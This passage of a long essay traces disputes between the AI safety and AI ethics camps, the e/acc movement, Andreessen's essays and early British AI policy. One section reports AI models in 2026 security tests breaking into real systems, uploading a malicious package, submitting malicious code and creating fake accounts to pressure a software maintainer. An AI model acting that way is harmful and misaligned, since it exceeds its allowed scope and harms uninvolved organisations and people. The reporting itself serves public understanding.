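Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further and attacked the ideas behind the warnings. In 2023 they began using the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres, a former longtermist, explained the less familiar ones in the Truthdig article *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically enhance human beings, and the extropians were the first organised transhumanist group. Singularitarians stress the intelligence explosion, and modern cosmists hope to colonise space and re-engineer the universe.

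Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build AGI descends from eugenics. In Torres's account, early eugenicists tried to improve the population by controlling who had children, and some of them developed the idea of going beyond humanity. From the 1970s, genetic engineering offered a way to alter individuals directly, and transhumanists later added AI as another method. In their 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises, Gebru and Torres argue that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of "safety" to escape accountability.

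On this view, doomers and accelerationists are closely related. Torres argued in Truthdig that both imagine a future in which immortal digital beings spread through space, and that they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone before that happens.

The acronym TESCREAL caught on. Torres's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen, a leading accelerationist, for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile. Even Asterisk's hostile essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* grants that the concept is useful where it brings out assumptions shared by people as far apart as Andreessen and Yudkowsky. But Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen considers any delay a death sentence for people AI could save. For anyone deciding what to do about AI, that disagreement matters more than their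 shared interest in space travel.

The intellectual origins of the extinction warnings also cannot show whether the danger is real. Hinton and Bengio reached their conclusions by watching neural networks improve, and the soundness of an argument about controlling machines does not depend on who first made it. Bristow and colleagues suggest separating the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it, so that people can reject a belief in humanity's posthuman destiny and still study how to keep AI under control. They also note that the critics are unsure how many AI developers hold the TESCREAL beliefs.

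In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Olle Häggström, a mathematician who works mostly on the safety side, accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton misleadingly. Hinton had said that digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, even though these were "happening now and need to be confronted urgently". According to Häggström, their paper leaves out the second half of the sentence, which would have shown that Hinton took present harms seriously. Häggström does grant Torres one point, that the heads of the leading laboratories endorse the safety camp's ideals while racing ahead like accelerationists.

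### Why a small probability can matter

Price argued that *Nature* had overlooked an elementary rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He did not try to show that AI would probably kill everyone.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather might make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. Price thinks the standard should be far stricter than NASA's when eight billion lives are at stake. He takes commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

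A modest case that extinction is possible is therefore enough to justify keeping an eye on it, but telling everyone to stop talking about it requires extreme confidence that it will not happen. Price doubts that *Nature*'s editors could have had grounds for such confidence, given how many leading researchers disagreed.

The usual objection, known as "Pascal's mugging", is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block any project by describing a large enough catastrophe. Gebru told Truthdig's audience that years before, an acquaintance had called AI the most important cause in the world. The acquaintance reasoned that so many people would live in the future that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence outweighed everything else. She found this ridiculous. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny, and he is right about the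 numbers, although many were guesses. His argument also doesn't depend on future generations. Häggström still accepts the longtermist case but now advises the safety camp to rely on it less in public, because the danger to people already alive is reason enough to act.

Price's rule shows that somebody should study the risk and prepare for it. It does not show how much money this work should get, or that newspapers should cover it every week, so a critic could accept the rule and still complain that the subject was getting too much attention.

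### Do extinction headlines crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this objection in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, so they could not choose them to fit the results. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

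Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductory texts on a single topic: AI's existential risk, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

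The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines. A positive number means they raised the rating. The adjusted p-value accounts for the testing of 69 hypotheses, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
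| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe and, in the first study, also more worried about immediate harms. Only one result favours the distraction hypothesis. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, though the adjusted p-value was just above the conventional threshold for significance. The third, larger study found a small, statistically insignificant change in the opposite direction.

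That makes the drop look like chance, but the third study did not exactly repeat the earlier ones. It had no British participants, and each person rated all the statements about each kind of outcome instead of just one. Hoes and Gilardi write in the body of their article that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. This is more accurate than their title, in which they present a failure to find an effect as a finding that there is none.

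In the third study, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though an existential catastrophe would be worse than nearly anything else. Some may have had something milder in mind or not thought hard about the scale.

The experiments cannot show how the two subjects compete for limited time or money. A participant could rate both risks a ten, but a legislator cannot spend the same afternoon on superintelligence and facial recognition, and a foundation cannot give the same dollar to both causes. The experiments also measured answers soon after participants read a handful of headlines, so they provide little evidence about the effect of months of coverage. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI,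 had complained in October 2023 about a shift in resources and in legislators' attention. That shift could have happened even if no newspaper reader became less worried about bias.

An earlier, smaller experiment also found no sign that attention to AI safety reduces concern about AI ethics. Friedrich surveyed students in 2023 as a project for an AI safety course and summarised the results for BlueDot. Students whose attention he had drawn to AI safety became more supportive of solving AI ethics problems, and those who worried more about one subject tended to worry more about the other.

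### Searches, followers, grants and laws

Häggström points out that attention to one field can either help or hurt its neighbour. If the total attention paid to the risks of AI is fixed, every gain for safety is a loss for ethics. But if extinction stories bring new people to the subject, some of them may go on to read about bias. In symbols, the change in attention to ethics is

ΔE = ΔT − ΔS,

where T is the total for both fields and S is the share that goes to safety. Ethics loses only if the total grows by less than safety does.

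In December 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and described himself as closer to the safety camp, looked for signs that extinction warnings had reduced or increased attention to present harms. He compared Google searches before and after the spring's warnings and found that interest in algorithmic bias, copyright and "AI ethics" had risen. He also used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. For most of the people, organisations and topics he checked, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. It was positive for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, at 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations, and negative for copyright, at −0.3. His figures also show a slight negative effect on searches for "AI ethics", though he did not stress it.

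Prominent ethics researchers gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before, and some, including Bender, gained many around the time of the warnings. Their organisations also continued to get grants. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021 and a two-year grant of $1.1 million in August 2023. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but gave no timetable.

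Grunewald found little sign of distraction in American policy, because President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. He counted Britain's AI summit as weak evidence of distraction, since three of its four round tables on risk covered topics related to existential risk.

He did not claim that this evidence was conclusive. His search model assumes that no hidden factor affects interest in both subjects, which he admitted was unrealistic. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so a change in their priorities might not have affected funding by the end of 2023. The rising totals also don't show how much the ethics organisations would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Still, a severe and immediate loss of attention or money should have been visible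 in the data, and he found no sign of one. He concluded that the two camps would do better to argue about how large the risks were, since agreement on that would largely end the dispute over distraction.

### Ethics researchers and attempts at peace

Some ethics researchers described a harm that such totals would not measure. Gebru told Truthdig's audience that a decade earlier she could ignore people who talked about AI destroying humanity, because much of the field laughed at them. By 2023, she said, those people were funding and building the leading systems, and she felt they were "actually preventing me from doing my job". Bristow and colleagues report that members of the safety camp had dismissed concerns about bias as "pet issues", and that some ethics researchers had suffered professionally for raising them, often at companies that now advertise their work on safety.

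Safety researchers had grievances too. Critics had called their concerns a fetish and a pseudo-religion, often without answering their arguments. Häggström found that demands for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. That may be partly because the safety camp was getting the headlines and had less reason to complain. The subject was so sensitive that Bristow and colleagues withheld several references and the names of people who had commented on their drafts.

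Bristow and colleagues argue that the two camps disagree mainly about how likely it is that there will be an AI people cannot control. The safety camp takes this possibility seriously, while the ethics camp considers it negligible for the foreseeable future. Their values also differ. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future people, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already worse off. Yet both camps distrust the companies' promises and support many of the same rules. Bristow and colleagues therefore recommend joint projects, experiments on disputed claims, and more "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side when it is right.

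Häggström wants people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms to ally against the accelerationists, who play down both concerns. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who observed soon after ChatGPT's release that users could easily get round its safeguards against racist language. Alexander argued that people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared murderous AI had the same problem, because the companies could not control their products. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, similarly argued that work on current problems could help prevent extinction.

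Researchers have been slow to take this advice. *Closing the Gap*, by bradleclerc, cites the network analysis *Mind the Gap!* as finding that 83.1% of collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics, and that the connection between the two fields disappears without the 1% of authors who do most to link them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes four ways of handling the tension: "radical confrontation", disengagement, "compartmentalized coexistence", and "critical bridging", which the paper explores.

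### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 AI models from several companies broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, but judged that they had discounted evidence that the environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A Meta model also entered another company's systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and Google confirmed similar break-ins by its own AI.

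These incidents do not fit neatly on either side of the old division. They count as present harm because the intrusions had already happened, to organisations that had not agreed to take part. They also resembled what the safety camp had predicted, since capable systems had pursued a goal in ways their makers did not want. Bristow and colleagues had anticipated this when they objected to calling the control problem "long term", because it might cause serious harm within a decade, "if not already".

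The ethics camp can reply that the builders are responsible because people set up the tests, gave the models their tasks and made the configuration error. That is true, and it strengthens the case for the liability and disclosure rules that Gebru and colleagues wanted. But human error does not explain everything the models did. The UK AI Security Institute reported another case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a test in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test, the model attacked just as often, even though it often said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately.

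## Effective accelerationism and Andreessen's essays

Häggström wanted the two camps to unite against the accelerationists, who had begun to organise online in 2022. They called their movement effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), jokingly mocking effective altruism. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen promoted the movement in two long essays, which brought it a much larger audience.

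### From a newsletter to investors' profiles

In May 2022 a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, and he and three other pseudonymous writers explained it in an online newsletter. According to RealClearBooks' *Where Has the Left’s Technological Audacity Gone?* (2025), the newsletter took the form of a ten-point manifesto that promised "the next evolution of consciousness" and quickly went viral. Many early readers were puzzled. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes the political scientist Samo Burja, who sighed that accelerationism was "now just a buzzword".

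It probably went viral only within a small circle. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* first heard of the movement several months later and took it for a "fringe novelty", as he recalled in *The Automation Race*. It seemed to consist mainly of bored technology workers who met in Twitter's audio rooms late at night to talk philosophy and complain about warnings over AI. Jezos explained in one of these rooms that his friends worked on powerful technologies and got depressed because "the whole system tells them that they are bad", so he wanted an ideology in which engineers and builders were the heroes.

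The bankruptcy of FTX in November 2022 probably helped effective accelerationism (e/acc), because it embarrassed the effective altruists whom e/acc mocked. By the summer of 2023 Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had added "e/acc" to their social media profiles.

### The argument from physics

In July 2022, Jezos and another founder, bayeslord, set out their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They started from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", the tendency of some matter to rearrange itself so that it absorbs more energy from its surroundings and gives it off as heat. They concluded that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. On their account, life spreads because living things do this well, and intelligence helps them find more energy to capture. They described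 companies and states as larger organisms competing for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to the most useful of them. They argued that people should therefore help the process along and follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations that use ever more energy. Jezos later described the goal as climbing the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they can use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy.

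England's work builds on a result that the physicist G. E. Crooks published in 1999. If a system can go from one state to another while exchanging heat with its surroundings, then

P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(ΔS),

where ΔS is the entropy that the process releases into the surroundings, measured in units of Boltzmann's constant. Entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out into useless heat. Billiard balls that roll to a stop have warmed the cloth very slightly, and the chance that this heat will flow back and set them rolling in reverse is practically zero.

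*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong post, finds no mistakes in England's derivation. England compared two possible end states of a system that receives energy from an outside source. Other things being equal, the system is more likely to end up in the state whose history gives off more heat. But other things are seldom equal, because the result also depends on how close each state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the process could run backwards, and how much the heat varies between the possible paths. Jezos and bayeslord kept the point about heat but left out these other factors.

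The omission matters a great deal in the post's examples. A tree turns sunlight into chemical energy and eventually into heat, but bare soil turns the same sunlight directly into heat, so the tree adds almost nothing to the total heat. Mercury receives roughly as much total sunlight as the Earth but has no life. Whether life appears depends on details of chemistry and temperature that nobody can calculate for a whole planet. England's theory does not apply to the universe as a whole, because the universe has no outside source of energy as far as anyone knows. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a sympathetic essay, also predicts that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics.

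Even if the physics were right, it would not establish what people should do. The LessWrong post points out that nature also had a "penchant for infant death", which people were right to resist. One reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. Mother Jones reports that e/acc's fans consider faster innovation both morally good and inevitable. But if it were inevitable, nobody would need a movement to promote it. If regulators can slow it down, people have a choice, and they need a reason other than inevitability to choose speed.

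Jezos and bayeslord could reply that a larger and more intelligent civilisation is simply good. Many of their opponents would agree, but this is an ethical claim that thermodynamics does not support.

The claim also led them to say they had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of life, a position most people would reject. Jezos called himself a post-humanist, and they compared attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the Earth. Peter Park, an AI researcher who runs a safety advocacy group, told Roose that e/acc was a dangerous ideology "inspired by replacing humanity with AI". Sympathisers called such charges a smear, arguing that the movement wants more consciousness in the universe and that killing everyone would leave less of it.

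That defence works only if the machines that replace people are conscious. Jezos and bayeslord thought unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out in evolution, but they gave no evidence that consciousness helps a system compete. If it does not, competition could fill the universe with machines that experience nothing, which would be a disaster by the movement's own standards.

### Markets and competing AIs

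Their case against regulation was more conventional. Jezos and bayeslord argued that officials try to steer a chaotic system with simple models and incomplete information, and that when the people at the top become corrupt, the whole hierarchy fails with them. In a free market many people try different things, and some of those things work. They cited the biologist R. A. Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises average fitness faster when fitness varies more. In the simplest version, each type in a population has a fixed growth rate *f*, and the average growth rate *F* changes over time as

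d*F*/d*t* = Var(*f*).

Supporters of effective accelerationism argued that rules making everyone behave alike slow progress by reducing variation. Many applied this argument to AI and expected AI systems competing for customers to serve people better than a few systems under government control.

Fitness in the theorem, however, means only the rate of growth. A factory that dumps its waste in a river may outgrow one that does not. Among AI systems, competition would favour those best at gaining resources, which is good for people only as long as the systems have to please people to gain them. Bostrom's argument about instrumental convergence gives reason to doubt that this would last. Customers also have little power to protect bystanders. During the security tests of 2026, AI models broke into the computers of organisations that were not using them, so those organisations could not have avoided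 the harm by choosing a better supplier.

The argument for experiment is strongest where mistakes are small and reversible. Bengio and LeCun disagreed about whether mistakes with AI would be like that, and a theorem about variance cannot show which of them was right.

### How it differs from Nick Land's accelerationism

In a footnote, Jezos and bayeslord traced the idea of capitalism as a form of intelligence to Nick Land, the British philosopher most closely associated with the word "accelerationism". Land wrote that capitalism and AI were speeding towards a "techno-capital singularity", after which people could no longer contain technology. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he argues that institutions are losing the ability to make decisions before it is too late, so "events increasingly just happen". He suspects that if a public conversation about acceleration is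 beginning, it is "just in time to be too late".

Land's theory describes a loss of control, and he does not promise that people will benefit. The founders of e/acc adopted his idea of a runaway process, but they expected it to turn out well and asked engineers to help. Their theory is more optimistic than his but less consistent, because they called the process unstoppable while constantly worrying that regulators would stop it. Land's reputation was also a difficulty because, as Roose noted, he had fallen out of favour after endorsing far-right ideas about race and authoritarianism.

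### "Why AI Will Save the World"

Andreessen helped create one of the first popular web browsers in 1993 and later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. On 6 June 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction, he published *Why AI Will Save the World*. In *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*, Guzman (2023) put its length at nearly 7,000 words.

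Andreessen argued that human intelligence has produced nearly everything people value and that AI will multiply that intelligence. He predicted that every child will have an "infinitely patient" tutor and every scientist a tireless collaborator. He called developing AI a moral obligation.

Andreessen dismissed extinction as a "category error". Animals fight for survival because billions of years of evolution have shaped them to do so, he argued, while AI is code that people write, own and control. It "doesn't want", he wrote, and will not come alive any more than a toaster will. LeCun had made a better version of this argument, in which engineers must still take care to build docile machines. Andreessen did not address the reason Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hinton had given for concern, which does not depend on AI being alive or malicious. A chess program, for example, can beat a person without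 being either. "It doesn't have goals" would also have been a poor guide to the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5 when it set up its fake accounts in 2026, whether or not it wanted anything.

Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who published notes on the essay, pointed out that Andreessen inconsistently describes AI as compassionate and infinitely helpful when discussing its benefits, but as only mathematics when discussing its dangers. Jacobs saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he thought Andreessen had answered that concern mostly with insults.

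Andreessen made a stronger point when he asked what would falsify the doomers' theory and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. Yudkowsky had admitted that nobody could calculate where the threshold was. But some steps in the doomers' argument can be tested, such as the prediction that capable systems will pursue their tasks in ways nobody wanted. Andreessen did not say what evidence would change his own mind.

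Andreessen divided the people calling for regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", terms that economists take from the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. The Baptists sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, and the bootleggers got rich because the ban removed their legal competitors. In AI, he wrote, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared disaster, and the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted the government to protect them from start-ups and free models. He thought the bootleggers usually win, citing the American banking reform of 2010, after which the largest banks grew larger. He also counted many researchers as bootleggers, because universities and foundations pay them to study the dangers.

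The theory is useful, and some critics on the left shared the suspicion of chief executives, but large companies' opposition to California's Senate Bill 1047 counts against it. The argument about salaries is weaker still. To support his claim that institutions pay people "to attack AI", Andreessen linked to a Stanford report, but Jacobs checked the report and found that it discussed benefits as well as dangers. And if income discredits an opinion, the same objection applies to Andreessen, who invests in AI start-ups. Disconnect, a technology blog, noted that his firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before that market collapsed.

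Andreessen also compared the AI safety camp to a doomsday cult that expects a sudden transformation of the world. The two are alike in some ways, but forecasts of disaster from nuclear weapons also resemble a doomsday cult's predictions, and that resemblance does not show whether they are right.

Andreessen spent the rest of the essay on more ordinary worries. He thought efforts to stop AI producing hate speech and misinformation would grow into general censorship. He argued that machines would lower prices, leaving people money to buy other things, which would create new jobs. Inequality would not grow, he wrote, because companies earn most by selling to everyone. He accepted that AI would help bad people do bad things, but wanted governments to respond by enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. He saw the greatest danger as China overtaking the United States.

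### The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

Four months later, Andreessen extended the argument from AI to technology in general in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that economic growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can keep supplying it. He argued that markets find the best uses for technology because the relevant knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers, and no central planner can collect it. He borrowed the term "techno-capital machine" from Land but insisted that "it serves us", a claim Land would be unlikely to make. He cited the economist William Nordhaus for the finding that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and concluded that innovation is inherently philanthropic. But that figure is an average over past inventions, so it is weak evidence about whether a particular new one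 will do more good than harm.

Like Jezos, Andreessen wanted far more energy. He proposed raising everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries and then multiplying it by 1,000, and believed that nuclear power could do this without damaging the environment. But Americans use about 9 kilowatts each, so eight billion people using 1,000 times as much would need about 72,000 terawatts. Almost all of that energy would end up as heat, whatever its source, and the Earth absorbs only about 120,000 terawatts from the sun. The plan could work only if people used most of the energy somewhere other than the Earth.

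His most quoted claim was that slowing AI would kill people. Preventing an AI that would have saved lives "is a form of murder", he wrote. The cost of delay is real, and people who want a pause should count it. Suppose that AI would save *L* lives a year, that *N* people are alive, and that a delay of *t* years would lower the probability of extinction by Δ*p*. The delay then saves more lives than it costs, on average, if

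Δ*p* × *N* > *L* × *t*.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI could save 10 million of them, a one-year delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of AI killing all eight billion people by more than an eighth of a percentage point. If AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be three quarters of a point. Andreessen can object that the risk is practically zero or that a delay would not reduce it, and even some people who signed the pause letter doubted that six months would achieve much. But his accusation of murder then depends on the toaster argument from his earlier essay.

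Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, asked about the lives AI might end and whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. Yudkowsky did, since he had been willing to give up his exception for AI trained on biology, but the March letter would have left nearly all medical AI alone.

The manifesto ends with a list of enemies and a list of "patron saints". Andreessen wrote that the enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, and named "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management", along with monopolies and regulatory capture. The saints included Jezos, bayeslord, Land and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet who wrote the Futurist manifesto of 1909 and later helped write the Fascist one. Andreessen adapted a passage from Marinetti about violent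 assault, replacing poetry with technology.

VentureBeat reported that the list of enemies shocked Silicon Valley. The *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein, quoted in New Savanna's *Ezra Klein on Andreesen's Reactionary Futurism [Starship Troopers]* (2023), called the manifesto "reactionary futurism" because it combined hopes for the future with contempt for modern society. Meyer shared the wish for abundance but objected that Andreessen had attacked everyone whose views lie between his own and those of the few people who see no good in AI. Meyer argued that risk management and ethics are ways of deciding how to reach a better future. He also found it implausible that a defence of free markets was, as Andreessen claimed, "not a political philosophy".

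The heads of Shopify and Coinbase praised Andreessen's manifesto. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84% of its roughly 108 statements but objected to accelerationism on AI's existential risk.

Andreessen put the ideas of the safety camp and the ethics camp on the same list, although the two camps were quarrelling with each other. Torres instead saw doomers and accelerationists as closely related, writing in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that on a five-foot map of ideologies, e/acc and effective altruism would be an inch apart, with AI ethics three feet away.

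### The press and the naming of Guillaume Verdon

Business Insider profiled the movement in July 2023 and described it as an obscure theory that Andreessen had adopted. In October, the technology publication The Information used the words "It's a cult" in a headline about the movement, four months after Andreessen had called the doomers a cult.

On 1 December, *Forbes* reported that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and now ran an AI hardware company, Extropic. Specialists at the University of Colorado Denver had compared recordings of the two voices and found a match. *Forbes* said naming him was in the public interest.

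Pirate Wires (2023), whose founder also worked for Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, attacked the decision the next day. It accused the reporter, Emily Baker-White, of exposing a man with "little influence or power", who had an early-stage start-up and about 50,000 followers. It also accused her of suggesting a link between his posts and white supremacy, argued that her real targets were Andreessen and Tan, and defended anonymity as a long-standing part of public debate.

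Verdon had more influence than his follower count suggests, since one of America's best-known investors had just named him a patron saint. While campaigning against AI regulation, he also had a financial interest that readers could not have known about. He was building an AI company, which announced $14.1 million in funding, according to Turing Church. That is a good reason to report who he was, even though losing anonymity is harmful. A writer without his connections would have had a much stronger claim to be left alone.

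Verdon gave his account a week later on the podcast Upstream, in *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023), and appeared on Lex Fridman's much larger show before the end of the month. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, had meanwhile warned a defence conference against the movement's attitude, saying that "you can't break things when you are talking about AI".

Roose published his profile on 10 December. It opens at a San Francisco nightclub in November, where hundreds of people attended a party called "Keep AI Open" under a banner reading "Accelerate or Die". The DJ was Grimes, who had signed the statement on extinction six months earlier. Sam Altman had signed it too, and had since joked to Jezos on Twitter, "you cannot out-accelerate me." Neither Grimes nor Altman clearly belonged to either of the two camps that reporters were describing. Roose now took the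 movement seriously because powerful people did, and he thought that its followers were still as enthusiastic after the unmasking.

Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, published after the crisis at OpenAI had made both movements famous, described their philosophies as a thin veneer on Silicon Valley's "same old impulses". That plausibly explains why some rich people adopted the labels, but it doesn't settle which side was right about the danger of AI.

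### Defensive acceleration, open models and plain doubt

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a position between the two camps in *My techno-optimism*, an essay of 27 November 2023 that responded to Andreessen. He agreed that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it usually does great harm. But he thought AI was different from earlier inventions, because it might become more intelligent than people and replace them as the dominant species.

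Buterin called his alternative "d/acc", in which the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wanted people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and tools for checking information. These defences would help against many threats without a powerful central authority, which he also feared. He doubted the e/acc hope that many competing AIs would keep one another in balance, because his experience with Ethereum suggested that such a balance is unstable.

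A weakness of d/acc is that many tools serve both attack and defence. An AI that finds security flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. And if a superhuman AI can get round any defence, better defences will only delay it. Buterin took this possibility seriously. In January 2025 he suggested that, if milder measures such as legal liability proved insufficient, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. This proposal is much closer to Yudkowsky's position than to Andreessen's.

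Some supporters of open models, which anyone can download and modify, also supported e/acc, but many, like LeCun, had other reasons for favouring open release. Some feared that a few companies would control AI, but people with that fear can still favour rules on its use. The main objection to open release is that nobody can recall a model afterwards, and users can strip out its safeguards.

Jacobs, Melanie Mitchell and Emily Bender all thought extinction by AI implausible, but none of them concluded that companies should build faster, and Bender wanted much stricter regulation. Journalists who sorted everyone into doomers and accelerationists had no category for them.

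### The movement and its founders by 2026

In October 2025 Verdon's company, Extropic, presented its first hardware, which uses random electrical fluctuations to do some of the calculations in generative AI. The company claimed that in simulations the design needed about 10,000 times less energy than a conventional chip on a simple image task. Although Verdon advocated ever greater energy use, his company was trying to reduce the energy needed for computing. Greater efficiency could well lead people to do more computing, however.

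The movement remained a loose online network. After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, invoked effective accelerationism by name, and its aims found support in the new administration. Critics changed their emphasis in response. In 2025, Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* objected that the movement's leaders present technology as inevitable and expect human dignity to give way to it.

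Andreessen had more means to pursue the cause than its founders, and his firm helped finance Leading the Future, the fund that Greg Brockman also supported. He has kept his main views. In Andreessen and Rogan (2026), *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, he argued that AI's effects would be overwhelmingly positive and that it would add to people's abilities more than replace them. A month later, in Andreessen and Girishankar (2026), *Beyond P(doom)*, he blamed regulation, policy and a lack of infrastructure for many of the largest obstacles to progress. But he has become more cautious about the pace of change. In 2023 he wrote that the world was poised for an "intelligence takeoff". According to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he now thinks that utopians and doomers alike overestimate how fast change will come, because eight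 billion people will be slow to adapt.

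## Britain: from the March white paper to the Bletchley Park summit

On 29 March 2023, the day the pause letter became public, the British government published a white paper on AI in which existential risk appeared only as an example of something unlikely. Seven months later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, read out the extinction statement in a speech, and the following week he hosted the first global summit on AI safety. The government published a document at nearly every step, so historians can date the change closely and rule out some explanations for it.

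### The white paper and the first £100 million

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) set out five principles, among them safety, fairness and accountability, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. Ministers planned no new regulator and, at first, no new law, because they feared that rigid rules would hold back innovation. Existential risk comes up in a box about a proposed central team that would track risks across the economy. The team would monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risk from AGI and the use of AI to threaten biosecurity. Ministers added that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating a certain degree of risk.

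The British government did at least propose to monitor the danger, which was more than most other governments were doing. In its *Response* to the white paper, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk calls the plan "encouraging".

On 24 April the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large general-purpose systems such as the one behind ChatGPT. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* said the money was for building "sovereign" British capability and getting companies and public services to use the technology, with the first pilots due within six months. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, also said that the greatest capability Britain could develop was in safety and reliability, because the public and businesses would then adopt AI with confidence.

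### Four weeks in May and June

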